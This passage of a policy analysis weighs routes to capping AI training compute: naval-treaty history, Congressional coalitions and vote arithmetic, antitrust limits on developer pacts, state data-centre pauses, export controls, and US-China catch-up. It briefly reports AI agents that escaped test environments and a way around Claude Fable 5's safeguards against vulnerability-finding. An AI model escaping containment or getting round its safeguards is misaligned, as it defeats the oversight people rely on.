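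The ratios worked like a developer-specific cap, since they were based largely on existing fleets. Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The government accepted this partly because the United States could have built far more ships in an open race. A challenger in AI might likewise accept a permanent disadvantage if it expected to fall further behind without a cap. Such an agreement may not last once the challenger grows richer. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

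The treaty limited the size of each cruiser and its guns but not the number of cruisers. Navies therefore began competing to build large cruisers, much as cigarette companies moved their advertising money into promotions. Cruisers were cheaper than battleships, so the treaty still saved money, but less than its negotiators had hoped. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to negotiate further cruiser limits but failed to agree.

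### The shipbuilders' man in Geneva

A pause in battleship building saved governments money at the expense of the companies that built the ships. Three American shipbuilders (Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding) paid William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, $25,000 to attend the Geneva conference. The United Press Association's *U.S. Naval Scandal* reported that he had earlier sought a court order to stop the sinking of ships under the 1922 treaty.

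The arrangement became public in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for another $257,655. Time's *Arson* reports that he claimed to have spent a six-figure sum to "break up the Geneva Disarmament Conference". The companies insisted they had hired him only to observe. New York Shipbuilding's president said his company needed to know how the talks were going because the industry's prospects in 1927 were so uncertain. Senator William Borah, whose resolution led to an inquiry, asked, "Are they living in an intellectual cave?", according to Time's *Epic Lobby*.

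The companies' defence is hard to believe in full. In a letter published with Hoover (1929), *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, Bethlehem's president admitted that Shearer had been an active propagandist for years, though he said senior managers learned of the hiring only afterwards. The companies also had wider interests in Washington. American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 seeking a 1928 law to support merchant shipping, according to *Shipbuilding Firms*, a newspaper report of the Senate hearings.

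It is much less clear whether Shearer changed the outcome. He gave reporters daily handouts with figures that even some British correspondents used, and a New York Times correspondent wrote that people in Geneva would have said he earned his money if the companies had hired him to wreck the conference. But when senators questioned him, Shearer denied claiming to have broken it up, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. He had reason to exaggerate his influence when suing for more pay and to play it down before the Senate.

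The conference could easily have failed without him, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. The three governments agreed to limit cruisers when they met again in London in 1930. Shipbuilders could perhaps delay a limit that governments wanted, but they couldn't stop it. Today's chipmakers would find it easier to stop a compute cap if the government opposed it too.

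### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Incumbents in these cases were more willing to accept a limit when they had something else to sell, received compensation for what they would lose, feared a worse rule or knew that their rivals would face the same limit. AI developers meet these conditions only in part:

| | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Carbon emitters, 2009–2010 | Navies, 1922 | AI developers, late 2026 |
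|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute | More expensive chemicals | Cleaner energy, for some | Cruisers | Inference, if the cap covers only training |
| Compensation | None | Free allowances | None | None offered |
| A worse alternative | Strict American rules | EPA regulation | An expensive race | Bans with little chance of passing soon |
| Rivals equally bound | Yes | Not abroad | Yes, in unequal shares | No |

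For AI developers, the closest equivalent to selling DuPont's substitute chemicals is serving more customers, but this gives them less reason to accept a cap than DuPont had to accept a phase-out. DuPont needed a law to create a market for its substitutes, whereas Anthropic can already sell inference.

Compensation would matter most under a limit on chips, because developers would still owe rent on machines they couldn't use. Free training allowances could offset some of that cost if companies could trade them, but voters who believe AI does more harm than good might object to giving its richest developers a valuable asset.

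AI developers face little threat of a stricter rule for now, because the bans Senator Sanders wants are unlikely to pass while President Trump dismisses even pacing. A company that expects no strict law has little reason to bargain for a mild one. DuPont changed its position within about a year and a half of the discovery of the ozone hole, so a serious accident could quickly change AI developers' thinking too. The July attack on Hugging Face has already changed what some of the developers' leaders say.

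Anthropic and OpenAI most clearly lack assurance that a cap would also bind their rivals. Meta opposes a shared slowdown, and no agreement covers Chinese developers. American CFC makers lost a fifth of the world market when only the US government acted, which helps explain why DuPont wanted a treaty. DuPont couldn't bind its European competitors by itself, and it got a treaty because governments were willing to negotiate.

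## Which coalition could pass a cap in Congress

A developer can't force its rivals to slow down, but Congress can. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The Associated Press has called 260 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will decide the last two. In the Senate, the AP counts 56 Democrats, including two senators who caucus with the party, leaving 44 Republicans (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

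A simple majority can pass a cap in the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a minority can block them by refusing to end debate (the filibuster). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

| Vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | If 20 House Democrats and 2 Democratic senators refuse |
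|---|---|---|---|
| House, to pass the bill | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate, to end debate | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 30 | 50 |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 11 | 13 |

President Trump would almost certainly veto a cap. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. On 19 November he spoke against regulation again at a summit in China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which might leave room for American rules. Both versions also have him opposing "anything to control and stifle" the technology.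 However, in June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release.

With Trump opposed, supporters of a cap need 67 senators to override a veto. Abolishing the filibuster, which Democrats are divided over, would let 51 senators pass a cap, but Trump could still veto it. According to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the filibuster, lost a leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has refused to commit himself. Democrats might also tax very large training runs through budget reconciliation, which lets 51 senators pass measures on taxes and spending, but they would still need Trump's signature or 67 votes.

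Supporters could also attach a cap to a bill that Trump wants, such as the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of one of these bills, with 81 votes in the Senate, the only override of his first term. But those senators voted to save a defence bill that leaders of both parties had already agreed on, and the leaders would probably drop a cap that threatened its passage.

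If Trump changed his mind, or let a bill become law without signing it, supporters would need only four Republican senators. Even four may be hard to get. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* argues that three Republicans might help Democrats on a given bill, but the fourth would supply the sixtieth vote and face a well-financed challenger in the next primary. This is a good argument about health care, the article's main example, because the parties have fought over it for years, but it is weaker for AI, on which they haven't fully taken sides. Republicans could also protect one another by announcing their support together in a larger group, such as ten, so that none of them casts the deciding vote.

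### The bills nearest to a cap

Two bills in the outgoing Congress would slow AI much more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced both in the Senate. They lapse when that Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile but detailed article, the Act covers sites with more than 20 megawatts of capacity and equipment suited to AI, and sites that companies use to develop or run AI at scale. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version has 20 co-sponsors, all Democrats.

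The freeze would last until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of AI products, union jobs at data centres and a community veto over each site. Those laws would normally need 60 votes in the Senate too, so 41 senators could keep the freeze in place for years by blocking them. A senator who wants only a short pause therefore has reason to vote against this freeze.

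A freeze on data centres also wouldn't directly limit the size of a training run. A developer that used a tenth of its chips for its largest run could use half of them for the next one and train with five times as much compute in the same time. It would have to take those chips away from customers and experiments, so it couldn't keep increasing its runs this way for long.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. People who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar call "the corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence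 Act*. Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has 12 co-sponsors for the House version, all Democrats. Neither version has had a hearing.

During the pause, this bill would impose an absolute cap of 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If a run of 5 × 10^26 costs $1 billion, as in the earlier example, a run at the cap would cost about $20 million, so the pause would affect many developers besides the richest. It would not cover some good models, such as Kimi K2.5, which Epoch estimates is below the threshold. An American company could apparently keep improving a model like that even though fine-tuning GPT-4 would be illegal.

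The permanent ban could be even stricter, depending on how it defines superintelligence. The definition in the sponsors' summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably fit that definition, so it might outlaw products the leading developers sell now. Common Dreams quotes a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed people across most domains. The leading developers could probably accept that one for a while.

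Democrats disagree about these bills. Senators John Fetterman of Pennsylvania and Mark Warner of Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, oppose the data-centre moratorium. If both voted against a cap, supporters would need six Republican votes to end debate and 13 to override a veto.

The Senate also has limited time for AI. Democrats plan to start their first 100 days with the cost of living, health care and investigations of Trump, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Sanders called for a national data-centre moratorium two days after the election, but party leaders don't seem to have made one a priority. Democrats can at least hold hearings on the bills without any Republican votes, because they will control the committees.

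### How a bill that passed 417–3 stalled

In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop households paying for power lines that data centres need. The bill stalled in the Senate twice within two weeks. Democrat Martin Heinrich blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote and proposed his own bill, the GRID Savings Act, which would make large data centres pay the full cost of the grid upgrades. Republican Bernie Moreno then blocked Heinrich's bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

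On 30 September the House bill got 57 votes in the Senate, three too few to end debate. Only four Democrats supported it. The bill would only have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay, and Schumer called it "totally optional", as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The vote also came five weeks before the election. Republicans had brought up the bill to help Jon Husted, an Ohio senator trailing in the polls, and Democrats had little reason to give him a victory. Republicans also had reason to make Democrats vote against lower electricity bills.

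By 1 December Congress had passed the permitting law described earlier, which would make data centres pay for grid upgrades. Both parties could accept a binding rule once it came in a larger package and the election was over. But the rule cost the industry little and didn't stop anyone from building.

The vote in September shows how a cap could lose support from both sides. Suppose training compute would grow 5x a year without a law. Each senator has a preferred growth factor and votes for any cap at least that loose:

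| Growth factor preferred | Senators | Votes for a cap at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 52 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 |
| No cap | 36 | – |

These senators could pass a 2x cap if the bill needed only 51 votes. If it needed 60, they would have to settle for a 4x cap, which would barely slow the industry. No cap could get 67 votes. If five of the senators who wanted no growth rejected the 4x cap as a sham, as most Democrats rejected the ratepayer bill, it would fall one vote short of 60.

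### What voters oppose

Supporters of both of Sanders's bills can cite public unhappiness with AI. But people who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion on how large a training run should be.

Americans voted on roughly 45 local data-centre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. These votes had real consequences, so in one way they are better evidence than a poll. But they are a poor guide to the whole country, because they took place where data centres were already controversial enough to get on the ballot.

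A cap on training would do little for those voters. If a company moved compute from training to customers, the neighbours wouldn't notice.

Surveys about AI in general are more relevant, but they don't show whether voters would support a cap. The two thirds of voters who expect AI to do more harm than good could still oppose a cap because China might not adopt one. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules. This is good evidence that most people would accept some delay for safety, but the question combined safety with data security and didn't specify how long the delay would be or what people would give up. Support for a 2x cap could be much lower after opponents advertised against it.

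Voters may also care more about other issues. Inflation and the economy helped decide the election, according to CBS News's exit polls. A senator would probably lose fewer votes by voting against a training cap than by supporting an unpopular data centre.

### Leading developers, safety groups and moderates

Anthropic and OpenAI could work with safety groups and moderates of both parties to pass a cap. If the companies expected to profit from it, this would be a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some members support a law for profit and others on principle. Both companies already want mandatory outside checks on frontier models, and both have lobbyists and allies in Congress. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar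 Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The coalition's members want different things from slower frontier development. Safety groups want time for research, and a growth cap could give them some of it. The developers want assurance that their rivals will face the same rules, so a cap would satisfy them only if it covered Meta and Google. Moderates mostly want to prevent an accident without giving China the lead, so it would satisfy them only if China had a similar limit.

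A cap that let compute grow by a factor of 4 or 5 would hardly restrict anyone, so nobody would have much reason to leave the coalition. At a factor of 2, moderates would start to worry about China, and Meta and Nvidia would lobby them hard. OpenAI and Anthropic might stay if the law covered every rival, though neither has said so. Both companies would leave if the cap stopped growth, since Amodei rejects a pause. Some safety groups would be glad to see that cap pass without the two companies.

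The safety groups may also split. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who expect a catastrophe soon might reject an audit law as too weak, just as Democrats rejected the ratepayer bill.

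A law requiring tests and audits might get 55 to 65 votes in the Senate, assuming nearly all Democrats and some Republicans support it. Josh Hawley of Missouri is a likely Republican supporter, since he proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025. A binding 2x cap would get far fewer votes, perhaps 30 to 45, because Democrats like Warner would worry about competition with China and Republicans would have to defy Trump. These ranges are guesses, since the Senate has never voted on either kind of law.

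### Progressives, populists and opponents of data centres

Sanders and his allies could try to combine progressives with populist conservatives, labour unions and people who oppose local data centres. These groups are already more united on slowing AI than the first coalition. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told the Associated Press. Some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker in September to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

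Republicans also have good reason to fear the data-centre issue. The Senate Republicans' campaign arm called it the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and several House Republicans in tight races co-sponsored the ratepayer bill. Republicans have broken with the technology industry before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies had wanted the ban.

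But that vote united senators who wanted strict state laws with others who thought states should decide, so it doesn't mean they would support a federal limit on AI. No House Republican has co-sponsored either of Sanders's bills, even though data centres are unpopular in many Republican districts. Members can easily oppose a data centre in their own district, but a national ban would also apply to districts where people want the jobs and tax revenue.

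A cap on the growth of training compute would give this coalition's members little of what they want. It might please progressives who fear superintelligence, but local opponents of data centres would still have the noise, and unions would still worry about automation. A moratorium on building data centres would suit the local opponents much better, but construction unions would lose work while it lasted. Stricter limits on building would give those unions more reason to side with the industry.

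The moratorium itself would get 5 to 20 Senate votes, at a reasonable guess. Ocasio-Cortez and her co-sponsors total 21 representatives, equal to about 8% of the number of Democrats in the next House. The same share of Senate Democrats would be four or five. Many legislators vote for bills they haven't co-sponsored, so the true number is probably higher, but reaching 60 would take more than ten times those four or five votes.

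This coalition could get far more votes for making data centres pay their own costs than for a cap, and Congress has already done much of that through the permitting law. But higher costs would not change the size of training runs.

### Security hawks

Members of Congress who see AI mainly as a contest with China want to control who gets advanced chips, and they have come closer to passing binding limits on compute than either of the other groups. Congressional leaders have already approved the defence bill's three chip measures, and the espionage scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang has emboldened China hawks, according to Business Standard. In November, Trump's Commerce Department issued a rule that requires data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get a licence before they export advanced American chips to customers there.

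Chip controls cap compute for China. China hawks can support them because they want the United States to stay ahead, and they would oppose a growth cap at home for the same reason. They would leave the coalition as soon as its limits covered American developers. Chip controls might get well over 60 votes in the Senate, but a growth cap on American companies alone would probably get fewer than ten votes from senators whose main concern is China.

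An agreement that bound China might win over some of the China hawks. They would want proof that China was complying, and a way to track chips abroad would help provide it. If Trump or a later president signed the agreement as a treaty, it would also need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. The hawks would then be a cap's most valuable supporters, because their colleagues would trust them to reject a deal that let China cheat.

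Hawks and progressives already overlap somewhat on export controls. The data-centre moratorium would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, and the superintelligence bill would use export controls to discourage development abroad. Hawks might vote for those sections on their own, but they would see a bill that also froze American data centres as a way to lose the AI race.

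### The cap that could come out of Congress

The coalition of leading developers, safety groups and moderates comes closest to passing a cap, because its bill could attract hawks without losing most Democrats. The other two coalitions can win votes on electricity costs and exports, but they lose most of those votes when the issue is training.

| Coalition | What its members could agree on | Who leaves first as it tightens | Guess at Senate votes for a binding limit on American AI |
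|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, safety groups and moderates | Tests, audits and reports of large runs | Moderates who worry about China | 30–45 for a 2x cap |
| Progressives, populists and local opponents | Making data centres pay their costs | Construction unions | 5–20 for a moratorium |
| Security hawks | Fewer advanced chips for China | Nearly everyone, once it covers Americans | Under 10, unless China is bound too |

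The groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some senators twice. No group is near 60 votes, and with Trump opposed, a cap would need 67. A binding cap therefore has very little chance before January 2029 unless he changes his mind. He might after a serious accident, and many Republicans would probably follow him.

If this coalition did pass a cap, it would most likely set a common ceiling for a few large developers, starting at or above the size of the largest existing training run. Moderates could defend that more easily than limits based on each company's past runs, which Meta and Google would attack as favoring OpenAI and Anthropic. The law would probably exempt small companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to spare them. Congress might also add special allowances for particular companies, as governments did with oil and cars, if it needed votes from senators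 who defend those companies' interests.

The growth factor would have to be acceptable to the last senator whose vote the bill needed, so a first law would probably set it near the industry's existing growth rate or leave the number to an agency that could tighten it after an accident. Hawks would also demand that the president be able to suspend the cap if China didn't accept a similar one. That power would let Trump suspend the cap even if Congress had passed the law over his veto.

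## Routes to a cap outside Congress

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down, and states could restrict data centres, whatever President Trump thinks of a cap. A later president, or Trump after a serious accident, could also use existing executive powers or negotiate a limit with China.

| Route | Authority | What it could bind | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among developers | The companies' own promises | Members only | Courts, or a rich developer that stays out |
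| States and local governments | Permits, land use, electricity rules | New sites and grid connections | State legislatures, Congress, courts |
| Federal executive | Mainly export-control law | Foreign access to models and chips | Courts, or the next administration |
| United States and China | A treaty or an agreement between leaders | Developers in both countries, if each government enforces it | Either government, and the Senate for a treaty |

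### What developers have promised one another

The broadest joint promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers for AI. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

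In the one-page accord, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. Both would report to an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including its statement that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

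None of this limits how fast a company may train, which helps explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign while opposing a slowdown. The promises aren't legally enforceable either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose lenient ones.

The administration met the signatories again on 3 December and announced target dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for its controls and "aim to" have held its first board review. A group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's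 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Why a pact on pace could be illegal

An agreement among AI companies to limit their pace would carry much more legal risk than an agreement on audits. The Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, and greater safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

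Companies can break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by agreeing to stop. AI developers who agreed to a cap would be holding back something they consider dangerous, not something that protects people as pollution controls do. That difference matters morally, but after the engineers' case it might not be a legal defence.

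Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's essay. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

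The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but they object to what they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts generally protect such requests.

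The suit looks weak so far. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and a shared opinion among executives isn't necessarily an agreement. Nobody had named a limit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models four days after the suit began, so it is hard to see what subscribers had lost. A pact that specified a growth factor and a starting date would give future plaintiffs much better evidence. They could also claim three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each, the companies would owe $720 million for each year it lasted.

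### Amodei's waiver and Sacks's answer

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate between the developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But the administration can't fully protect them by itself, because consumers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, although the companies said federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

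Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and it has already created one that might apply. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence. The members then have a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. Trump wants AI to advance faster, but a future president could argue that slowing a dangerous technology serves national defence, though a court might disagree.

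David Sacks says the developers need no antitrust exemption and can simply slow down, which is right for a company acting alone. Altman similarly said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a law to start giving people confidence in its safety. But a shared slowdown requires assurances between rivals, and asking for them creates the antitrust risk. If one developer announced that it would halve its next training run provided the others did the same, and they then did, a court could well call that an agreement.

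A lawful pact would still bind only the companies that joined, so it would probably need either Meta's consent or a government willing to pressure Meta.

### Pauses on data centres

States can act faster than Congress, and several are about to do so. Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, began pausing new grid approvals and state permits in August and widened the pause in September, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, has promised to go further, with an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for Texans. She wants companies to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

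Republicans still control the Texas Senate, 19 to 12, so a permanent law would require a deal between the parties. The legislature's regular session begins in January and lasts 140 days, and the one after that isn't until 2029. If the parties don't agree, Hinojosa could try to keep the pause in place for years, unless a court rules that she lacks the authority.

Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Texas, Ohio and Georgia account for about four fifths of the capacity planned in those states:

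| | Planned capacity | What the incoming governor wants | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | An immediate moratorium until new laws pass | Republican state Senate |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A moratorium until projects meet conditions on labour and energy | Republican majorities in both chambers |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction | Unclear, since Democrats gained ground |
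| All nine states | 158.6 GW | Pauses of different kinds | Varies |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) gives a higher number, 12 of the 34 governors whose races had been decided. That count comes from another tracking group and includes support for bans as well as pauses.

Cleanview calculates that the 158.6 GW is 41% of the planned total, which implies that companies have announced about 387 GW nationwide. That is roughly three quarters of average US electricity use, so most of these projects will probably never be built. The pauses will stop some projects that would otherwise have been built, but far less than 41% of that capacity.

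### Why training can move

A pause on new sites would at first have little effect on the largest training runs. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling, and existing data centres can supply that. If compute grew 5x a year and chips became no more efficient, a run two years later would need 3.5 gigawatts, about as much as Anthropic expected to have for all uses in 2026. A national shortage of sites would then begin to limit training, though a developer could still split a run across several sites or train for longer.

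A pause in nine states wouldn't create a national shortage. By Cleanview's figures, the other states have about 228 GW of planned capacity, more than 60 times Anthropic's 2026 total. Training is also easy to move, because no customer is waiting for a response and the computers can be far away. A developer could also train abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on exporting advanced chips exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

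A state could instead regulate training runs. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models above a compute threshold, and the state could write a growth cap for any developer that does business there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and none could easily give up its customers there. Such a law would be a much more direct route to a cap than a moratorium on buildings, but it would also attract more opposition. A governor could veto it, as Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress could preempt it. The Justice Department would probably sue, since Trump ordered it in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. A judge might also rule that one state lacks the authority to limit the growth of a national industry.

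### The night Washington switched off Claude Fable 5

The Trump administration has shown that it can restrict a model within days of its launch. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

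The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping to find software vulnerabilities. The company called the flaw narrow and disagreed with the order, but complied. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days earlier, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

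The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI agreed without an order when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

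The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawyers questioned whether the controls could cover access to a model, but no court had to decide because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### Why export controls don't amount to a growth cap

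Export law covers what reaches foreigners, so the government would have trouble using it to limit the size of a training run. A company that trains a huge model in Texas and lets only Americans use it has exported nothing. The government could, however, use export law to make the run harder to staff. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as an export even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. If the Commerce Department refused licences for work on models above some compute threshold, developers would have to take those researchers off the project, though a company with enough American staff could continue.

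Compute thresholds have a precedent in export law. In President Biden's last days in office, his administration issued a rule that required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it before companies had to comply. The rule restricted exports of finished models, and the Biden administration didn't claim a power to stop anyone from training one.

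A president could try to stretch an old law further, but the courts might stop him. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authority from Congress to push power companies from coal to cleaner sources. A cap on a whole industry's growth would invite the same objection. Judges tend to defer more to the president on national security, but a federal judge paused the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

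Informal pressure might work better than any of these laws. A president who wanted a cap could ask each large developer to promise one. Most would probably agree, knowing that their next model might otherwise be restricted as Fable 5 was. But the president could drop such a cap as easily as the Commerce Department dropped its restrictions, or use it to punish a company he disliked, so developers would have little reason to trust that it would bind their rivals the following year.

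### Whether an American cap would help China

Any cap that covers only American companies faces the objection that China will use the time to catch up. Critics raised it against the suspension of Fable 5. We can't tell from that suspension whether they were right, because it affected only one company's newest models for eighteen days while other American developers kept working.

How fast China caught up would depend on how much of its progress comes from American models and methods. Suppose Chinese developers have been keeping pace with the frontier, some months behind. By their own efforts they would advance at a fraction a of the old American speed, and copying supplies the rest. If a cap slows the Americans to a fraction s of their old speed, there is less to copy, so the Chinese slow down too:

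months to catch up = lead in months ÷ (a × (1 − s))

The AI Futures Project's estimates, a lead of 4 to 8 months and about a year to close it if American progress stopped, imply that a is around 0.5. With a lead of six months:

| American speed under the cap | Half of Chinese progress comes from copying | None of it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half the old speed | 24 months | 12 months |
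| Four fifths of the old speed | 60 months | 30 months |

Copying therefore means that a cap would reduce the American lead less than the objection suggests, though it would still eliminate the lead eventually. China might take longer to catch up than the table implies, since the last few months of a gap are presumably the hardest to close by copying. It might catch up sooner if its own chips improved quickly or American export controls failed. Someone who would tolerate a two-month American lead but never a Chinese lead could accept a mild cap for a year or two, as long as the president could suspend it.

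The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. If Chinese spies stole the parameters of the best American model, its developer would lose its lead at once, however much it had spent on training. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security before they build even more valuable models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two governments had already held a first conversation on AI that month as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China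 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

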